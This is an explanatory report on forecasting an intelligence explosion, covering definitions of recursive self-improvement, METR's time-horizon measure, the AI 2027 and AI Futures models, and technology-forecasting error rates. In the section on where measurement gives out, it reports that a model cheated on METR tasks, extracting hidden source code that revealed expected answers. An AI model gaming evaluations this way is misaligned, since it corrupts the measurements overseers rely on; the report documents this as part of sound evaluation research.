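# Forecasting an Intelligence Explosion: Trend Extrapolation and Bottleneck Arguments

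## What exactly is being forecast?

An intelligence explosion is a large, AI-driven acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for an acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. The idea rests on a loop in which AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. Writers have discussed this loop since the 1960s, for most of that time as a distant possibility. It has become a practical question because leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research, and AI systems already write most of their code.

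People who try to date an intelligence explosion reason in two ways. Some measure how fast AI abilities have grown and extrapolate the trend. Others look for something that AI research will run short of, such as chips, data, human judgement or time, and ask how much the shortage will slow progress. The dates the two groups produce often refer to different events.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

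The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built by 2000.

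In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) identified the assumption the argument depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain halves each time, as Chalmers also supposes, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

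The modern version of the argument replaces machine design with AI research, but the same gap remains. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers have assumed it would. By their definition, AI can automate research once it makes technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with AI doing the same work for the same money would therefore advance at the same pace. Even if it did speed up, the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

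### Four links in the chain

A forecast of an intelligence explosion therefore has to answer four questions:

1. When can AI do all the work of AI research?
2. Does research then go faster, and by how much?
3. Does the faster research feed a further speed-up?
4. How far does the acceleration run, and for how long?

Even the automation question has several versions. Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task of that research at least as well as human researchers, at equal or lower cost. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the terms used since Good and shows that other writers set different thresholds. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones. At "adequacy", AI can just about keep a sector going without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output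 would rise if the people left. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set a much higher threshold, at which AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their definition includes a huge speed-up, so a forecast of when AI will reach that threshold already answers part of the next question.

The case for a speed-up rests mainly on the number of AI researchers that could work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate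 assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it does not consider whether so many workers would have enough to do.

A larger workforce might still give progress only a one-time boost. Progress could triple in speed, hold that pace for a while and then slow back down as the easier ideas ran out. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. That happens after full automation only if the returns to research, which economists call r, exceed 1.

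Acceleration at one moment also does not imply permanent acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the loop is strong enough for a time and then weakens. Physical limits must end the process at some point, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. A loop that runs for six months and stops would count as an intelligence explosion under some definitions but not others.

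The four questions also overlap in time. AI could speed up research, and that speed-up could start to reinforce itself, while humans still do part of the work. But the feedback loop is easier to analyse if research is fully automated.

### One vocabulary, several events

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which strictly defined "recursive self-improvement", an older term that writers had used in several senses. The table compares their definition with those in the two September 2026 papers.

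| Work | Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement | An AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy |
| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI drives an acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress accelerates with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs held fixed |
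| Cunningham and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

These events can happen separately. If an AI builds its successor alone in 2029 but takes as long as a human team takes today, Anthropic's milestone will have been reached without any acceleration. If people still choose the research directions but AI does the rest so quickly that three years of progress fit into four months, Chan and colleagues would count that as an intelligence explosion, even though Anthropic's milestone would not have been reached.

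A 1996 calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, shows what "infinity in finite time" means. AI designers double their own speed after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time their speed would have doubled infinitely many times. No physical process can do this, so a forecaster who takes the definition literally has to answer "never", even if they expect a decade of progress in a single year. Here, an intelligence explosion means the compression of years of progress into months or less. This definition is still open to interpretation, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet turned it into a precise test.

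Some people use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any contribution AI makes to improving AI. By that definition, it has already happened. According to a note from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, the competing definitions cause much confusion. Two of the economists' co-authors explain in the note that they stopped using the phrase as a technical term. In May 2026, Clark put the probability of recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense at 60% or more by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Axios described the event as an AI model fully training its successor. That forecast is about autonomy and leaves open how fast progress would be afterwards.

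### The quantities that forecasters use

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it can complete with a stated probability, here 50%. Anthropic reports that one of its models had a time horizon of about an hour and a half on software tasks in early 2025, and that another reached 12 hours a year later. That is an eightfold increase, or three doublings in twelve months, for a doubling time of four months. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, the same growth would have taken 21 months.

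Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so one, two, four and eight hours are evenly spaced. Steady doubling makes a straight line, which can represent very fast growth without an explosion. If the doubling speeds up, the line bends upwards.

Progress comes from hardware, meaning more and better chips, and from software, which covers algorithms, data, code and the way researchers work. Algorithmic efficiency, one part of software progress, measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The distinction between hardware and software matters for timing because a company can put an improved model to work on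 research almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

Computing power, or compute, has three uses in AI research. Training compute produces the final model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs existing models, including any that work as AI researchers. All three use the same chips. If a company with 100,000 chips devotes 60,000 to training and 20,000 to running AI researchers, it has 20,000 left for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips or cutting training would use up those 20,000.

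Economists describe the strength of such dependencies with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to experiment compute, 10% more experiment compute yields about 5% more research. When effects form a feedback loop, their elasticities multiply. If 1% better algorithms make models 0.8% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable find new improvements 0.5% faster, then 1% better algorithms raise the rate of improvement by 0.4%.

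A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening, so a median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never. A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. Someone might put 60% on full automation by 2035 and 50% on self-sustaining acceleration given that automation. The chance of both is 30%, and we can infer very little from this person's median date for automation about when an explosion would come.

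### Trends and scarce inputs

The case for extending trends rests on past progress. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, and that it has not yet seen progress slow on any capability it can measure. People predicted obstacles throughout. Some were real, but engineers found ways around them. For example, as human-written training data became a constraint, developers of mathematics and coding models turned to data that the models generate and check themselves. A forecaster in 2022 could have extended the trend without knowing which workaround would succeed. On this view, the trend already reflects many obstacles that were overcome, so anyone who names the next one has to explain why it differs from the earlier ones. Research judgement is the ability people most often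 say AI lacks today, but AI may learn it too, as it has learned other things it once failed at.

The bottleneck argument is that a process is limited by its scarcest input. If AI makes nine tenths of research work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has met a mild case of it, because AI now writes code so quickly that human review has become the slow step. The bottleneck argument is also a good answer to the appeal to past trends. Those trends arose while researchers, chips and data all grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would multiply while the supply of chips stayed fixed, and past trends don't show what would happen then.

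Trend extrapolation and bottleneck arguments have complementary weaknesses. Extending a straight trend line can date the arrival of AI that handles month-long projects, which bears on automation, but it cannot by itself date an explosion, because an explosion is a departure from the line. A bottleneck argument must specify how much the bottleneck limits the pace of progress. A ceiling at ten times the current pace would still permit a year of progress at today's pace in about five weeks, and the scarce input may grow or be replaced. The METR note lists shortages of data, of experiments and of several kinds of compute that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but it does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

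### Mid-2028 or 2050?

Published forecasts can differ by years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extends the time-horizon trend with its own model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives medians for the arrival of an automated coder of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. An automated coder is an AI that can take over all the coding work of a leading AI company. The group's test is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August.

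In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a panel of AI experts' median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

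The panel's AGI is a much broader milestone than an automated coder. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated coder only has to replace one profession inside one company, so it could exist for years before AI reached the panel's standard in law, nursing administration and sales. Neither milestone is an intelligence explosion. An AI could even meet some definitions of AGI without being able to help automate science, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes of the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus.

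But part of the gap is a real disagreement. The same experts also forecast when a model will succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks, a measure that trend-followers use, and their median was 2030. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model had reached that success rate on tasks of one and a half hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027.

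## How is a trend in AI capability turned into a date?

A forecaster who uses extrapolation to date a milestone needs to know how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it must be to reach the milestone. Most benchmarks are a poor basis for this because they report a percentage. A score of 90% on a set of coding problems doesn't show how close a model is to being able to run a research project. The time horizon measures capability in hours of skilled human work, so a forecaster can compare it with the length of a project.

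### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure for METR. The method starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

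These people start each task with no prior context. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

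p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, a model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and about 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long.

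The horizon measures the human labour a task would need, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. One of the measure's main creators corrected this misreading in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

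The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR tried other shapes on the models released between 2019 and March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than either a constant number of added minutes per year or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and, without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

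### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the time horizon would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year, respectively. Later estimates of the doubling time, from Anthropic and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), are about four months.

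A trend fitted to a short window shows a real acceleration sooner, but it relies on few models, so small changes in the data can easily shift it. Using its old tasks, METR had estimated doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Revising the tasks cut both figures by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The revision lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

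METR then found that its fitting program had mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every success curve too shallow. A correction in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January doubling times were calculated before this correction, so they are probably slightly too short.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, casts further doubt on the fastest rates. It drops METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, while outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.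 GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, so a trend line that starts there is steep partly because it includes this easier range. But growth was also fast above 30 minutes, where all of the eightfold rise that Anthropic reports for the year to early 2026 took place.

Whether this pace can last depends on its cause. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links it to reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful results. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company can multiply a small budget item several times over in a year, but once the item is large, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

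### From 12 hours to a work-year

The corrected horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Suppose AI could take over research once its 50% horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is about 167 times the Opus 4.6 horizon, or 7.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, AI would get there in 657 days, in late 2027. At 131 days per doubling the date would be autumn 2028, and at 196 days it would be early 2030.

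The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One work-year, 50% success | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten work-years, 50% success | 10.7 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 10.7 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

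Making the target ten times longer always adds 3.3 doublings, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. That delays the date by 10 to 21 months, depending on the doubling time.

Requiring greater reliability has a similar effect. Setting p to 0.8 in METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a forecaster who wants 80% success has to add those 3.4 doublings to the total.

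The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. METR also tried giving every model the same β, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 35 minutes for 80%, which are only 2.4 doublings apart.

An error in the starting value changes the date less than the choice of doubling time does. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was six hours instead of 12, the milestone arrives one doubling later, a delay of three to six and a half months. Choosing a different doubling time moves the work-year date by more than two years. The right target is largely a matter of judgement. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. Much of what a researcher does in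 a year could be divided into shorter pieces, which suggests that a work-year is too strict a target. Other evidence suggests that it is too lenient, because real projects depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals that no program can score, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the same trend to support their view that AI could soon automate most AI research. They take the doubling time since 2024, about three months, and conclude that by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take human experts several months, as many AI research projects do. They call such extrapolations tentative and do not specify a success rate. With three-month doublings, a starting point of 12 hours at 50% success would lead to tasks of about five work-years by mid-2028, while 70 minutes at 80% success would lead to nearly six work-months. The claim could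 therefore hold even at 80% success, but not if growth also returned to a slower rate. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would not reach three work-months until spring 2029.

### Where the measurement gives out

All these dates rely on extending the line far beyond the tasks that produced it. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None of the tasks would take longer than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Its progress report for February 2026 describes the collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost all of the tasks (METR, 2026).

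Having few tasks was already a problem at shorter horizons. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, a range in which the original collection had only 14 tasks. When METR excluded the tasks it had published, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR believes the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

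The human completion times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this adjustment is very uncertain.

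With few long tasks to constrain the curve, even the easiest tasks affect the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, though it should have stayed the same or risen. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length.

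The measure came closest to breaking down in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

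METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At the 131-day doubling time, using the highest instead of the lowest would move every forecast date by about 20 months. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable way to assess one model, but because it relied partly on the trend, a forecaster cannot use the model as fresh evidence that the trend is continuing.

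On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes far longer tasks than before, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

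These results affect the choice of target more than the trend itself. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If this kind of judgement improves more slowly than coding, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year on coding tasks well before it could run a year-long research project.

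Naam makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than METR's chart implies. He finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish the long-term rate, but the finding fits METR's observation that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

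Forecasters can avoid the problem by using a different measure. In a November report on Anthropic, METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such an index has no 16-hour limit, but it isn't in units of human work, so a forecaster still has to decide which score would be enough to automate research.

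### The AI 2027 model

A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that every doubling takes the same time. The best-known forecast built on METR's data allowed for each doubling to take less time than the last. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, along with a model of when the crucial step, a "superhuman coder", might arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

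The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend. It began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Eli Lifland chose ten years, more than 16 doublings. The model calculated when the horizon would reach the target and added some months for the AI to become cheap enough. It then moved the date earlier, on the assumption that AI would speed up research before then. Repeating the calculation many times, with different values drawn for the uncertain quantities, produced a range of dates.

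The other method first estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to get from there to an AI that could cope with real work at an AI company.

In the time-horizon method, the forecasters gave about 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for all of them is:

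S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9S = S − T and S = 10T. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in a period ten times as long as the first doubling.

If the first doubling took 131 days and started in February 2026, the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. It would pass one work-year at the start of 2028, about nine months earlier than with constant doublings. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so a horizon that began at 12 seconds would become infinite on the same day as one that began at 12 hours. The date does depend on how much each doubling shortens. If each took 5% less time than the last, the total time would be 20 times the first doubling, and the date would move to 2033. At 15%, the total would be 6.7 times the first doubling, and the date would be mid-2028.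 The measured horizons are too noisy to tell such small percentages apart.

### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. Titotal argued mainly that a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. The chief example was the superexponential curve. Titotal showed that two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, could both fit the past data closely. One led to an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other to a horizon of a few months, so the forecast depended on a choice of curve that the data could not settle.

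Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it reproduced neither the horizons METR had already measured nor a plausible history of how much AI had sped up research. Other objections were that the model treated the starting horizon of 15 minutes as exact, although METR's measurements had wide margins of error, and that it used the recent doubling time when a long-term forecast arguably needed the long-term one. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

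The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted that the program miscalculated the speed-up of research. Correcting this alone would have moved the median date by about nine months. With all the corrections and improvements, the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

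The project said the error caused much of the mismatch with the historical horizons. After the fix, the superexponential version matched those horizons better, but the exponential version matched them worse. The project admitted that the improvement was partly luck, since nobody had run this check before publication.

It did not concede the main point, and said it should have put more weight on superexponential growth, not less. One argument starts from the definition of the horizon, which compares AI with people. An AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling cannot reach in finite time. If such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some point. The other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many kinds of new knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires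 more of the same ability to plan, notice mistakes and stay on course. An AI with this ability would improve at all long tasks together.

The argument from the definition shows that the curve would bend eventually, but it gives no reason to expect the bend before 2,000 hours rather than long after. The argument from skills is plausible, but the measurements so far give it little support. Fithian found that above 30 minutes, multiplying task length by a given factor adds about the same difficulty however long the task already is. If long tasks shared one underlying skill, the added difficulty should shrink as tasks get longer. His data include few long tasks, so this effect could still appear at greater lengths.

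The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of such a forecast. The project compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course. It argued that anyone choosing a long course of study is already betting on how soon advanced AI will come, even if they don't put a number on it, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to build models but a weaker reason to trust a particular median, given that fixing mistakes in a single model moved the median by more than two years.

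### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project replaced its old forecast with the AI Futures Model. The new model still relies on METR's horizons, but it ties their growth to "effective compute" instead of the calendar. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a company trains with twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The date of a milestone depends on how fast effective compute grows, so a shortage of chips or investment makes the date later, and AI that speeds up research makes it earlier.

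The model works in three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model works out how much effective compute that takes and when a leading company will have it. Until then, AI that speeds up coding also speeds up the improvement of algorithms.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do the whole job.
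3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself without human researchers, either faster and faster or with fading force.

In the later stages, better coding helps less and less, because a company with unlimited programmers still has limited compute for experiments. The fastest outcomes therefore depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. The project says only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

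Because the forecast depends heavily on one series of measurements, the forecasters also look at other signs of progress. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model predicts future uplift, so observers can check its predictions against what happens long before an automated coder exists. Another sign is revenue, which in late 2025 was about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies combined and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this calculation some weight, but notes that revenue trends often change and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

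With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet and for shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive in 2085 or later. By April 2026, he had moved his median two years earlier, to mid-2030.

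In December, Lifland also gave a 30% chance that AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and a 60% chance within three years. The model's own estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The new model keeps the feature that titotal criticised most. This feature is a single adjustable number that sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. When one reader of the critique set this number in the public version so that doublings never get easier, the model's date for the automated coder was 2042.

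## How well have forecasts of this kind done?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be scored, because nobody has seen one. But people have extrapolated technology trends for decades, and researchers have checked many of their forecasts against what happened. The record on AI is shorter and consists mostly of predictions about test scores, revenue and similar quantities one to three years ahead.

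### The falling costs of 53 technologies

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on the cost and production histories of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with later data. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

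The two laws were hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially, which makes both give nearly the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases they even err in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasters face the same choice when they tie time horizons to either the calendar or effective compute. As long as effective compute grows steadily, past data can barely distinguish the two methods, but they would give different dates if that growth slowed or sped up.

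Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They collected 66 cost histories for products including transistors, solar panels, beer and polyester fibre, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each possible past date, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and projected that rate forward. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

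In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The typical error is then roughly:

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true rate of improvement, so more data does not reduce it. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging that rate, which affects the forecast more with each year of projection and less with more data.

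With three years of data, the typical error of a forecast three years ahead is √(3 + 9/3) × K, or about 2.45K. With seven years of data, it is √(3 + 9/7) × K, or about 2.07K. Using only the most recent three years therefore makes the typical error about 18% larger. For a forecast ten years ahead, it makes the error about a third larger.

These windows roughly match METR's trends for models since 2023 and since 2019. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in the time horizon typically differs from its average by one doubling a year. After three years, the typical forecast error would be 2.4 doublings with the short window and 2.1 with the long one. At 131 days per doubling, those errors are about ten and a half months and nine months.

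The 18% is too low, because a forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years of data. Farmer and Lafond's full formula allows for this by multiplying the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.5 for seven years of data and 3 for four years. For three years it has no finite value, so a forecaster with so little data can hardly estimate how wrong the forecast might be.

All this assumes that the underlying rate of improvement stays the same. If AI progress really sped up around 2023, older data would pull the estimate towards a pace that no longer applies. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used more data, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested in detail. Most of their technologies evidently kept a fairly steady pace for that long. This favours METR's long-run trend unless there is a specific reason to think the rate has changed, and the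 growth of reinforcement learning may be one.

The errors also grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good years tended to follow good years. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, and extending that trend from 2013 to 2030 implied a total fall of about four fifths. The method still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

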